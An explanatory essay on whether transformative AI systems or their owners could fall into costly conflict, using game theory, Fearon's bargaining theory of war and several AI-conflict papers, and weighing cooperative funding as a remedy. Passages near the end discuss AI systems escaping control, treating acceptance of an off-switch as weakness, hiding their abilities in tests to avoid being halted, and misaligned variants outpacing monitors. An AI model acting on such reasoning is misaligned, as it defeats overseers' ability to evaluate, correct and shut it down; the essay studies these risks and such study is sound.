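# Conflict between transformative AI systems or their owners, and whether cooperative funding can reduce it

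## Who might fight, and in what sense it is a collective action problem

Advanced AI could lead to conflict between two or more very powerful AI systems, or between the companies and states that own them. They could go to war, sabotage each other or carry out threats, and all of them could end up worse off than under an agreement they could have made. No conflict between systems this powerful has happened yet. Researchers in a small field that draws on game theory, machine learning and the study of war have worked on the problem since about 2019. Some researchers and funders rank it above every other coordination failure that AI could cause.

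Transformative AI systems are powerful enough to change most important aspects of society in a practically irreversible way. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three levels. Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI would change most of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would bring change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources it has. Writers on conflict often mean the highest level. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses an older definition by the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, which compares the change to the industrial revolution. No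 one in this literature requires the AI to have a human-like mind.

An owner is the company, state or other body on whose behalf a system acts. Many papers use the term "principal" instead, including *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact.

### The possible parties

In the most literal case, the AI systems themselves are in conflict. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes two companies that each train a system to negotiate for them and deploy it without first talking to the other company. The systems have not interacted before, and each has whatever idea of a fair deal it learned in training.

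Owners can also fight each other directly, with AI as a tool. Clifton stresses that cooperation could fail catastrophically among people who have only narrow but powerful AI, so the danger doesn't depend on autonomous agents.

Conflict between AI and humans is the remaining case, and it fits the subject less neatly. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) separates "vertical" coordination, where a human has authority over a machine and wants it to obey, from "horizontal" coordination, where several principals all have preferences that count. Alignment, the work of getting a system to want what its owner intends, is a vertical problem, while most research on conflict is about horizontal ones. But a system that escapes its owner's control and can do serious damage becomes a separate party, and what it would settle for becomes a bargaining question. Clifton's list of open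 problems includes whether aligned systems could cooperate with misaligned ones.

Solving alignment would not settle the horizontal problem of conflict between AI systems or their owners. If two states claim the same territory and each has a perfectly obedient system, the systems will be on opposite sides of the dispute. Hammond and colleagues make this point about diverging interests in general, and it is the main reason to treat conflict separately from the reliability of any single system.

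### Conflict, racing, accident and collusion

Conflict here means a costly clash that leaves every party worse off than some agreement available to them. Hammond and colleagues define it more broadly, as any outcome off the Pareto frontier (the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing) among agents whose interests partly overlap. Their definition includes an overfished lake and a race to the bottom on legislation. They acknowledge that others use the term more narrowly. This breadth suits a taxonomy, but it groups wars with hurried product launches, even though the two call for different remedies.

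Racing means developing AI faster, or with less safety, than the rivals would jointly choose. It can happen without conflict, since two companies can race for a decade without attacking each other. Conflict can also happen without racing, as when two states attack each other's data centres over a border dispute unrelated to who is ahead in AI. Racing can lead to conflict, for instance if the side that is falling behind decides to strike while it still can, but that needs a separate argument.

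Accidents are harms that no party chose. Some come from malfunction and some from miscoordination, where agents share a goal but still get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues ran a small demonstration of miscoordination with two fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model. One copy had learned the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other had learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the fine-tuning. Both copies had the same goal of letting the emergency vehicle through, so they had no conflicting interests to bargain over.

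Rivals can keep the peace by cooperating at the expense of bystanders, as firms do when they collude. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in places with two competitors, according to research that Hammond and colleagues summarise.

### Three games

Game theorists describe such situations with payoff matrices. One party picks a row and the other picks a column, and each cell lists the row party's payoff first and the column party's second. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither party can gain by changing only its own choice.

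In the Prisoner's Dilemma each party gains by defecting. The numbers are Clifton's:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting gets a party 0 instead of −1 if the other cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the other defects. So both defect and get −2, although both would have got −1 by cooperating. Clifton gives the arms race as the standard application, where each side would like mutual disarmament but neither wants to disarm alone.

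Racing between AI companies can also be a collective action problem. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe one company cutting its spending on safety to gain speed. Its rivals then expect to rank lower, so they cut their own safety spending to catch up. The companies end up in about the same order, but every product is riskier. The argument requires at least a moderate advantage for whoever comes first. Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants often do better in other markets, since they can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes, and they present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. They argue that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety in this way because regulation, liability and market pressure already make unsafe products expensive.

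Chicken is the game of two drivers heading straight at each other, where each wants the other to swerve. Cooperating here means swerving:

| | Swerve | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Drive on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In Chicken, which fits standoffs and ultimatums, each driver does better to drive on if the other swerves and to swerve if the other drives on. The game has two stable outcomes in which one driver yields, and a third in which both choose at random. With these numbers, each driver in the third outcome drives on with a probability of 10%, so the chance of a crash is 1%. If the payoff from a crash were −100 instead of −10, each would drive on 1% of the time and the chance of a crash would fall to 0.01%. The main worry is therefore commitment rather than random choice. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to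 swerve, so both have a reason to do it first. Clifton fears that AI systems or their overseers could fall into a similar "commitment race", each hurrying to bind itself to carry out its threats.

In Bach or Stravinsky two people want to go to a concert together and differ over which one. Stastny and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

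Both want to agree, and neither can gain by breaking an agreement once they have made it. They can still end up with nothing if each holds out for the agreement it prefers. In this symmetric version, tossing a fair coin that both can see gives each an expected payoff of 2.5 and is hard to object to.

Suppose the Bach concert is now worth 4 to one player and 1 to the other, while the Stravinsky concert is worth 2 to each. Bach has the larger total, 5 against 4, but Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, 2 against 1. A coin toss between them gives the highest product of expected payoffs, 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, which is the criterion that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining. Each solution follows from a reasonable principle. If one company trained its negotiator to maximise the total and the other trained its negotiator to protect the worse-off player, the two systems could insist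 on different concerts and both get 0, even if neither side was greedy. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. The game fits negotiations over a treaty or settlement in which everyone prefers a deal to none but they disagree about the terms.

Real disputes combine these games. Two states that negotiate a cap on AI training face Bach or Stravinsky over where to set the cap and a Prisoner's Dilemma over whether to respect it. If one of them threatens sabotage to get its way, they are also playing Chicken. The matrices leave out private information and long negotiation, which are both central to the theory of war.

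### Testing the label

Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem as a situation in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest. They loosened an older definition by the philosopher Jon Elster, which requires defecting to be better for each party whatever the others do. The looser version requires only that defecting be better given what each party expects the others to do.

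The Prisoner's Dilemma passes both tests. Chicken fails Elster's, because driving on is disastrous if the other driver does too. It can pass the looser one, because two drivers who each feel more than 90% sure that the other will swerve will both drive on. Bach or Stravinsky passes neither, because the players have no separate "defect" option that would benefit them while the other cooperates.

Askell and colleagues put trust, meaning confidence that the other side will cooperate, first among the factors that help companies cooperate. They add in a note that the effect reverses in anti-coordination games. In Chicken, which is one of these games, a side that is confident the other will yield has a reason to press on. A programme of mutual reassurance could therefore calm a race and make a standoff worse, depending on what each side becomes confident of.

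A fight between two parties is better described as a bargaining failure. Bargaining fails when the parties fight even though some division of what is at stake would leave both better off than fighting. The set of such divisions is called the bargaining range. Often the reason for the failure is a commitment problem: one party cannot bind itself to keep an agreement once circumstances or relative power change. This is not free-riding in the strict sense, which means benefiting from a good that others provide. Neither of two hostile states can leave the other to provide peace, because peace requires both to refrain from attacking.

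With many owners, conflict starts to become a collective action problem in the strict sense. Suppose a scheme to monitor AI development costs 10 and spares each of twenty states an expected loss of 1. The scheme is worth 20 to the states together, but a state that funded it alone would pay 10 to save 1. Each state benefits whether or not it contributes, so all of them have reason to wait for the others. Peace and safety are then public goods, and the textbook prediction is that the world will spend too little on them.

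The shortfall is worse when bystanders are also harmed. Askell and colleagues note that AI failures can hurt people who are neither customers nor shareholders, including future generations, who have no way to penalise a company today. This applies at least as strongly to war, because two owners deciding whether to fight will give much less weight to other people's losses than to their own. The parties' interests can also conflict with the public's. Companies in a price war, for example, face a collective action problem, but their customers benefit from the lower prices. The term "collective action problem" describes only the parties' position, so whether outsiders should want them to solve it has to be judged case by case.

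### How the framing developed

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, wrote in 2019 about companies and product safety. Their worst case was a race that left everyone with riskier systems than the companies themselves wanted, and deliberate attack played hardly any part in it. They drew on an earlier model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong and others.

Clifton's agenda, published in January 2020, shifted the focus to war, coercion and extortion, which he grouped with social dilemmas as "cooperation failures". He wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with futures that contain suffering on a cosmic scale, which regards strategic threats by powerful AI as one of the most likely causes of such futures. That concern explains why threats get so much attention in this literature, but readers who don't share it can still use the analysis.

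In December 2020 Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, broadened the problem further to include any case in which people, machines or organisations could improve their joint welfare, such as traffic and pandemics. They took the agents' basic preferences as given. They also counted citations, using keywords as a rough proxy, to show that their own field gave disproportionate attention to games of pure conflict such as chess. These games received around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

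Each step attracted more supporters but made the problem slightly less clearly defined. By the time of Hammond and colleagues' survey, a technical report of the Cooperative AI Foundation, "conflict" included both racing and war. But evidence that companies underinvest in safety is not evidence that their systems would go to war.

### Two kinds of cooperative funding

Cooperative funding is an umbrella term for two uses of money that work by different routes.

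Research grants for cooperation are philanthropic, public or company money for research on how AI systems and their owners can cooperate. They try to make the parties better at reaching good outcomes without changing the payoffs. Dafoe and colleagues name four things to build: understanding of other agents, communication, commitment and institutions. The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes developers can make the systems themselves more cooperative before deployment. For the grants to reduce conflict, somebody has to find a method that works, developers or governments have to adopt it, and it has to hold up when the stakes are high. The research can also backfire. A commitment device is anything that makes a promise or threat binding and lets others see that it is, so it can help an extortionist as well as a peacemaker. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that some cooperative skills are closely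 related to coercive ones.

Shared money between rivals means funds that competitors pool, pay one another or promise to share so that each has less reason to race or fight. It works by changing the payoffs. In the lopsided concert, if the payoffs are in money, the Bach lover can hand over 1.5 of her 4. Both then end up with 2.5, which beats the 2 that each would get from Stravinsky, so the principles no longer clash. The best-known proposal for sharing among AI developers is the windfall clause, a binding promise to give away a set share of any extremely large future profit. A pledge to share can also be an assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough others, or all of them, sign, so that nobody risks being the only one to give.

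Developers can promise to share money without waiting for a scientific result, but the promise works only if the developer that wins the race keeps it. By then the winner may be strong enough to refuse to pay, and rivals who expect this have the same reasons to race as before.

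## Why rational parties might fight

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. If both know this beforehand, they should be able to agree on a settlement that gives each side roughly what it expects from fighting, without the destruction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what prevents such settlements, and much of the work on conflict between AI systems starts from his answer.

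### Why some deal beats fighting

Suppose A and B both claim a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and each side uses up resources worth 10. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 50. B prefers any settlement that gives it more than 30, which leaves less than 70 for A. The bargaining range for A's share therefore runs from 50 to 70, and its width of 20 equals the total resources the two would use up by fighting.

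In Fearon's general formula, with the prize scaled to 1, both sides prefer a settlement to war if A's share is between p − c(A) and p + c(B), where p is A's chance of winning and c(A) and c(B) are the two sides' costs of war. A change in power moves this range without narrowing it. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. If A's chance of winning rises from 60% to 90%, the range moves from 50–70 to 80–100, and A has no more reason to fight than before. An attacker's expected gain therefore doesn't explain a war. With a 60% chance, A expects to gain 50 from war but would do better to accept a settlement of 55.

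The result assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that the parties don't enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes cause many wars, since states can pay each other or trade one issue against another. He mentioned Mafia families that avoided fighting over construction contracts by drawing lots.

Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that if A and B can't divide a territory, they can hold a lottery that gives it to A with a probability of 60%. The lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 from war. Even a party that likes risk should prefer the lottery to war, because it offers the same gamble without the damage from fighting. In the version of Clifton's research agenda that the Effective Altruism Foundation published as a series of posts, two countries take their odds from a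 war simulator they both trust, and a single draw from it decides who gets the territory. But the loser can ignore the draw and send in its army anyway.

Fearon also sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who leave the costs of their wars to other people, although he considers the second group very important in practice. If neither leader in the example bears the costs, war is worth 60 to one and 40 to the other, and the bargaining range shrinks to a single point. The head of a state or an AI company could easily be in this position.

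### What each side knows about itself

The range can also disappear if the parties disagree about who would win. Suppose A still puts its own chance of winning at 60%, but B puts its own at 65%. A holds out for 50 and B for 55, and a prize of 100 can't satisfy both. Their estimates add up to 125%, and the extra 25 is more than the 20 they would save by not fighting.

Such a disagreement doesn't explain a war by itself, because the parties could resolve it by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that private information, combined with a motive to misrepresent it, keeps them from doing so.

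Suppose A makes B a single offer, which B can accept or answer with war. The prize and the costs are the same as before, but only B knows how strong it is. B is equally likely to be strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance. War is worth 60 to a strong B and 20 to a weak one, so these are the smallest offers each would accept.

| A's offer to B | If B is strong | If B is weak | A's average |
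|---|---|---|---|
| **60** | B accepts, A keeps 40 | B accepts, A keeps 40 | 40 |
| **20** | War, worth 20 to A | B accepts, A keeps 80 | 50 |

The low offer is better for A on average, although it leads to war half the time. A knows the odds and accepts the risk because the safe offer would give a weak B 40 more than it needs to accept. A would switch to the safe offer if it thought B was more than two-thirds likely to be strong. It would also switch if war cost each side more than 20, so more destructive weapons could prevent this war.

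B can't solve the problem by telling A that it is strong. A weak B would make the same claim, because it would get 60 instead of 20 if A believed it, so A learns nothing from the claim. A strong B gets 60 whether or not A believes it, so it has no reason to give up anything to prove its strength.

A claim is more credible if a weak party would hesitate to make it. Fearon lists some of states' costly signals, such as building weapons, mobilising troops and making public commitments that would embarrass a leader who backed down. But the signals that best distinguish strong parties from weak ones often create a real risk of war, because a strong party fears war less.

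In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its own army had improved, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced the improvement. Secret cyber capabilities pose a similar problem, because if an AI company proves that it can break into a rival's network, the rival can fix the vulnerability.

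Private information explains some wars better than others. Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and after that long the parties usually have a good idea of each other's strength and resolve. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims, whereas in the standard models better information leads to a settlement.

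The theory is also poor at predicting individual wars. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example above, war depends on whether B happens to be strong, which an outside observer can't see. So the theory can identify conditions that make conflict between AI systems more likely, but it doesn't give the probability of conflict.

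### Promises that a stronger party would break

War can also break out when both sides have complete information. Suppose the prize comes in two parts, with 100 available now and 400 later. A has a 60% chance of winning a war today, and the winner would take both parts. If A waits, its chance falls to 20%. War still costs each side 10.

If A fights now, it has a 60% chance of winning the full 500, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 500 − 10 = 290 to A. Under peace, A can get at most 100 today. Later, B could fight for the other 400 with an 80% chance of winning, which is worth 0.8 × 400 − 10 = 310 to B. B won't accept less than that, so A can get at most 90 of the 400. Peace is therefore worth at most 190 to A, and A attacks.

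Both sides would prefer a deal that gave A 300 in total and B 200, because the war is worth only 190 to B. But A would take 100 now, and B would have to hand over another 200 later. B would then keep 200 if it honored the deal, but could get 310 by fighting. Even if B means its promise today, A can work out that B will have no reason to keep it.

Powell's general condition for this kind of war is that the rising side's gain in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side gets what it could by fighting now. In the example, B's position improves from 190 to 310, a gain of 120, while the surplus is only 500 − 290 − 190 = 20. A smaller shift would allow peace. If A's chance fell only from 60% to 45%, B could credibly leave A 190 of the future prize, and peace would give A the same 290 it expects from war.

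Powell (2004) found the same mechanism in models of coups, secessionist civil wars and wars between states. In each model, the parties have limited resources today, they can't bind themselves to future transfers, and power shifts quickly. War can be avoided if one of these conditions doesn't hold, for example if B can pay enough up front.

The advantage of striking first creates a similar problem. If whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time, and fighting destroys 10 of value for each side, a surprise attack on a prize of 100 is worth 60 to either side. No division of the prize gives both sides that much. Parties may also dispute something that is itself a source of power, such as high ground on a border. A party that gives up some of it today will be weaker in the next negotiation, so it may prefer to fight while it still holds it. A large stock of advanced chips would create the same problem.

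### Disagreements that more intelligence might not remove

Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that very capable AI systems could end up fighting even if they were better than people at spotting bluffs and found ways to make their promises binding. Skill at bargaining doesn't determine which deals a party finds acceptable or what it believes before seeing the evidence. On this view, even superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev might have failed to resolve the Cuban Missile Crisis.

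**Incompatible standards of fairness.** Normative disagreement, as in the lopsided concert, can also lead to war. In the first example, suppose A's system believes that a fair division follows the odds of winning, which gives 60 to A and 40 to B. B's system averages that division with an even split, which gives 55 to A and 45 to B. If each refuses anything below its own fair share, they fight over a difference of 5 and lose 20 between them, even though neither has private information.

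Torges suggests that B might refuse 40, even though war is worth only 30 to it, because it may have committed itself to rejecting unfair offers so that others can't exploit it. A system could pick up such a commitment in training, by imitating people who have it, or its overseers could build it in. Torges points to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. In one large comparison, average offers ranged from 42% to 48% among Western university students, and from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. This supports the idea that people learn their standards of fairness from those around them. The idea that separately trained AI systems would differ in the same way still rests on an analogy with people.

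The parties could also fight a limited war over such a disagreement and then resume negotiating. Torges accepts this possibility but adds that very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments could rule it out.

**Different prior beliefs.** A prior is what a party believes before it sees the evidence. Suppose two systems consult the same war simulator. A's system starts as if it had already seen A win eight of ten runs, and B's system as if it had seen A win two of ten. Both then watch A win six of ten new runs. A's system now puts A's chance of winning at 14 in 20, or 70%, while B's system puts it at 8 in 20, or 40%. A holds out for 60 and B for 50, so they fight. After a hundred new runs with sixty wins for A, the estimates would be about 62% and 56%, and A and B could easily make a deal.

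Fearon's definition of rationality excludes this case. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who held that rational parties with the same information must have the same beliefs, and he attributes disagreements about a complex world to limits on rationality. Torges replies that many priors are reasonable, and that the random starting values of a neural network or incidental features of its training could determine which one a machine learning system has. Both agree that such a disagreement could cause a war, but they differ over whether to call the parties rational. That question matters less for preventing the war than whether the systems will see enough shared evidence for their beliefs to converge. They may see very little evidence of how a new kind of opponent behaves in a crisis.

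**Races to commit first.** Clifton's agenda credits the idea of a commitment race to the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote about it in 2019. Suppose A in the first example binds itself to refuse anything below 69. B then does best to accept 31, which is still better than war. If B instead commits first, to refuse anything below 49, A does best to accept 51. If both commit at the same moment, their demands add up to 118 and they fight.

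Suppose the two sides would have settled on 60 and 40 if neither had committed. Each side then gains by committing unless it thinks the other is at least 90% likely to commit too, because giving in almost completely is hardly better than war. The agenda notes that transparency can help or hurt. A country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished. But transparency also gives each side more reason to commit, because a commitment influences only those who can see it.

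**Agreeing on a standard.** The two systems could try to agree beforehand on a standard of fairness. But in the example, one standard is worth 5 more to A and the other 5 more to B, so choosing between them is another bargaining problem. They could toss a coin, but B might object to even odds, and then they would need a rule for choosing the odds. Torges describes this as "incompatibility problems all the way down".

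One reply, which Torges also considers, is that advanced systems may be reasonable. They could look together for principles that both find good enough, and not commit to a standard before they have talked. Torges answers that training is not guaranteed to produce such systems, and that development may have fixed their standards before they talk.

The regress shows that logic alone doesn't force the parties to agree, but it doesn't make failure likely. People have no agreed theory of fairness either, yet they settle most of their disputes. In the example, each side would lose 10 by fighting and only 5 by accepting the other's standard, so a system that weighs the consequences has a good reason to give way. But a system that always gives way is easy to exploit, so developers might train systems not to. The outcome therefore depends on whether developers train the systems to treat their standards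 as opening positions or as fixed rules.

Torges thinks developers have a better chance of agreeing on a standard now than their systems will have later. The developers don't yet know which standard will favour whom, but they know they want to avoid a catastrophe. This makes their problem closer to choosing which side of the road to drive on, where any shared rule will do.

### AI against humans

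Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems that have their own goals, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humans. The paper leaves out much more powerful systems because they wouldn't bargain with humans. The systems it does cover could fight without having a government, by waging something like a civil war inside existing states.

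In Goldstein's version of the model, war destroys a fraction d of all resources and side A wins with probability p. Both sides then prefer a settlement to war if A's share is between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). (The paper misstates the upper limit.) If the chances are even and war destroys 20% of the resources, each side expects 0.4 of the original total from fighting, so both do better with any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6.

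Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about p. No one has fought such a war, so there is no record to learn from, and a score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a chance of victory. Biological weapons might be useless against software, and researchers understand little of how a trained system reaches its decisions. Goldstein concedes that all this could leave both sides equally uncertain without making them disagree. The argument therefore also relies on differences in how humans and AI systems analyse evidence, and on human overconfidence. Leaders who regard AI as a docile tool may put their own chance of victory at 100% and see no reason to negotiate.

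The other main danger is a rapid shift in power. AI systems tend to improve with more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AI may increasingly speed up its own development. Humanity would then face the same choice as A in the third example, which is to attack now or trust promises from a party that will soon be much stronger. Compromise is especially hard if the dispute is about power itself. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, and so do humans who let an AI improve itself. But as the example showed, growth in AI capabilities can cause a war only if the shift in power is large compared with what the parties would save by not fighting.

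Goldstein also asks whether the two sides could keep a war limited, and uses a game called the Stag Hunt:

| | Total war | Limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Each side does better with limited war if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too. Human enemies often find such limits without talking, by using what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, obvious stopping places such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. These limits tend to work because they apply to both sides. But AI systems may have no civilians or cities for an enemy to spare in return, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

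Goldstein's proposed remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on their growth, more trade between humans and AI, and political rights for AI systems. Another is to give AI a physical territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect. Some of these proposals conflict. Goldstein wants AI systems to analyse evidence as humans do, so that the two sides agree about their odds of winning, but also suggests building a wide variety of systems that think very differently from one another, so that they find it hard to unite. A territory would also make its owner more powerful, and in Fearon's theory concessions that shift power can lead to war. Goldstein offers arguments and historical parallels but doesn't estimate how likely a war between humans and AI is.

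### A peace that could leave humans worse off

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) asks whether peace would be good for humans if AI were far more capable than they are, a case Goldstein leaves out. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Some economists and heads of AI companies hope that AI will keep depending on people, so that the relationship continues to benefit both, whatever the AI's goals are.

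Mohseni objects that bargaining guarantees a party only what it would get if the talks failed. In the first example, B would accept as little as 30. If B had owned the whole 100 before A arrived and then settled for 30, it would have lost 70, even though the agreement was peaceful and wasted nothing. Methods that only help the parties reach agreement would prevent the war without improving B's share.

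The model divides one unit of resources between humanity and AI and treats each as a single party. It uses these quantities:

- θ is the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help.
- x̄ is the share of resources that humans need to keep supplying that help.
- x(h) is the share that would make humans as well off as they were before AI.
- γ is the damage humans could do to the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its potential output.
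- α is the AI's alignment, or how much weight it gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1.

Proposition 1 concerns an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. A division of resources can benefit both sides only if θ, the AI's independence from humans, is less than 1 minus the larger of x̄ and x(h). Such an AI will give humans at most the fraction of its output that their help adds, 1 − θ. Suppose AI makes the resources in human hands five times as productive. Under the paper's payoff function, humans then need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before, so x(h) is one fifth. If x̄ is smaller than that, a mutually beneficial exchange is possible until the AI is 80% independent. Once it is fully independent, humans can keep their fifth only if they can threaten to destroy more than a fifth of its potential output. The AI would then be better off without humans, so Mohseni doesn't count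 this as mutualism.

Even an AI that depends on humans may not treat them well. Under Proposition 2, if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, humans get little more than what keeps them working or what they would have if talks failed, whichever is larger. In the same example, if a tenth of the resources is enough to keep humans working and failed talks would leave them with less, their payoff is about 0.39, compared with 0.63 before AI.

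Proposition 3 shows that α, the degree to which a fully independent AI cares about humans, must be at least κx(h) / (κx(h) + b), where κ is the AI's capability and b is the human payoff before AI. In the example, this minimum rises from 0.76 when κ is 10 to 0.97 when κ is 100, though the exact numbers depend on the units for the two payoffs. The minimum approaches 1, or perfect alignment, only if the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that its use for extra resources grows without limit compared with what humans gain from them. Under Proposition 4, the human share never grows, and may shrink, when the AI becomes more independent, gains bargaining power or can make a breakdown worse for humans.

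Fearon's two problems also arise in the transition to independent AI. In Proposition 5, humans can halt the transition, and they do so if they expect worse terms afterwards, even when a binding promise from the AI would have left both sides better off. This is like the third worked example, with a halt in place of a war. Mohseni concludes that people should seek binding promises while they can still halt the transition. In Proposition 6, if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, highly capable systems, including aligned ones, will hide their abilities in tests. This holds if such systems are not too common and expect to gain more from hiding than they lose by it.

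Proposition 7 replaces the single AI with a population of variants and assumes that those keeping more resources for themselves spread faster. Misaligned variants then take over unless their expected penalty is at least the share of resources that aligned variants give to humans. If aligned variants give humans 20% of their resources, and monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and confiscate 80% of their resources, the expected penalty is 40% and the aligned variants survive. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, misaligned variants take over once they make up more than half of it.

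Humans aren't a single party either. According to Proposition 8, if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each ends up no better off than without a deal. Bargaining power then belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, and everyone else depends on how that group treats them.

Mohseni's propositions follow from the model, but the forecast also assumes that more capable AI will need humans less, be less vulnerable to harm from them, bargain harder and be able to hurt them more. New kinds of work might instead keep people necessary. If human productivity grew as fast as AI capability, the required alignment could also stay well short of perfect.

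The writer Matthew Barnett objects that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts that humans would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without affecting what they have. But humans could end up worse off even without a war if the AI outbid them for land, energy and materials.

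## Is this the most dangerous coordination failure?

Bargaining theory explains why capable AI systems or their owners could fight. It doesn't show that a fight is more likely or worse than the other ways AI could go wrong. The argument that conflict is the most dangerous coordination failure needs several further premises.

### The argument and its premises

The argument's first premise is that several powerful systems with different owners will exist at the same time. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle, and developers can cheaply run millions of copies of a trained system. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 call for research proposals, cites work at Google DeepMind on the possibility that highly capable AI will emerge from networks of specialised agents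 rather than as one large system. But the argument requires at least two parties that can each do enormous damage. The spread of agents doesn't guarantee that, because copies that work for one company aren't rivals, and weak agents can't fight a catastrophic war even in large numbers.

The losses must also be very large. Torges compares a standoff between AI systems to the Cold War and thinks that failure could mean nuclear war in the best case, and far worse if weapons have advanced by then. The worst cases include human extinction and futures worse than extinction. Even a war that humanity survived could prevent much of what people might otherwise have done with the resources of space.

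Aligning AI systems with their owners doesn't prevent a clash between the owners. Torges points out that in 1962 the American and Soviet governments both regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe. Each would probably have preferred complete surrender to such a war, yet they came close to starting one. The example supports the premise only in part, because the two governments did reach a settlement. Alignment might even give rivals a new reason to fight. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* asks how a country would react to news that another was about to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people) fully under the builder's control.

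Greater negotiating skill doesn't guarantee agreement, because even skilled negotiators can have incompatible standards of fairness or good reason to distrust each other's promises.

The last premise is that early design choices may be hard to reverse. A system that fails to reach agreements in training usually gets a lower reward, so it learns to get along with the kinds of partner it meets there. It may do much worse with a system that another company trained separately. Torges cites studies in which people cooperated less with people from other cultures than with people from their own, but considers this weak evidence because distrust of strangers could also explain it. Companies might also find such problems in time, because they could release a series of weaker systems first and adjust them until they get along. Torges expects this to depend on how fast and how smoothly AI develops.

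If each of these five premises has a 70% chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold is about 17%. The chance of a catastrophic war would be lower still, because the premises only make such a war possible. Even that lower chance could easily be enough to make the danger serious. But ranking it first also requires showing that every other coordination failure has a smaller expected loss, which the five premises don't address.

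### Who makes the claim

The main texts on the subject do not claim that this is the most dangerous coordination failure. Torges calls bargaining failure a "unique existential risk", but "unique" refers to how the risk arises, not to its size. Clifton describes his agenda as covering "a critical component" of the effort to make transformative AI safe and beneficial. Dafoe and colleagues call problems of cooperation "ubiquitous and important". Hammond and colleagues state that risks from many interacting agents are "by no means the only risks posed by AI".

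The Center on Long-Term Risk comes closest to ranking the dangers, but it aims to address worst-case risks, and its claim about strategic threats concerns the causes of extreme suffering. A reader who mainly wants to prevent extinction could accept that claim and still rank another danger higher.

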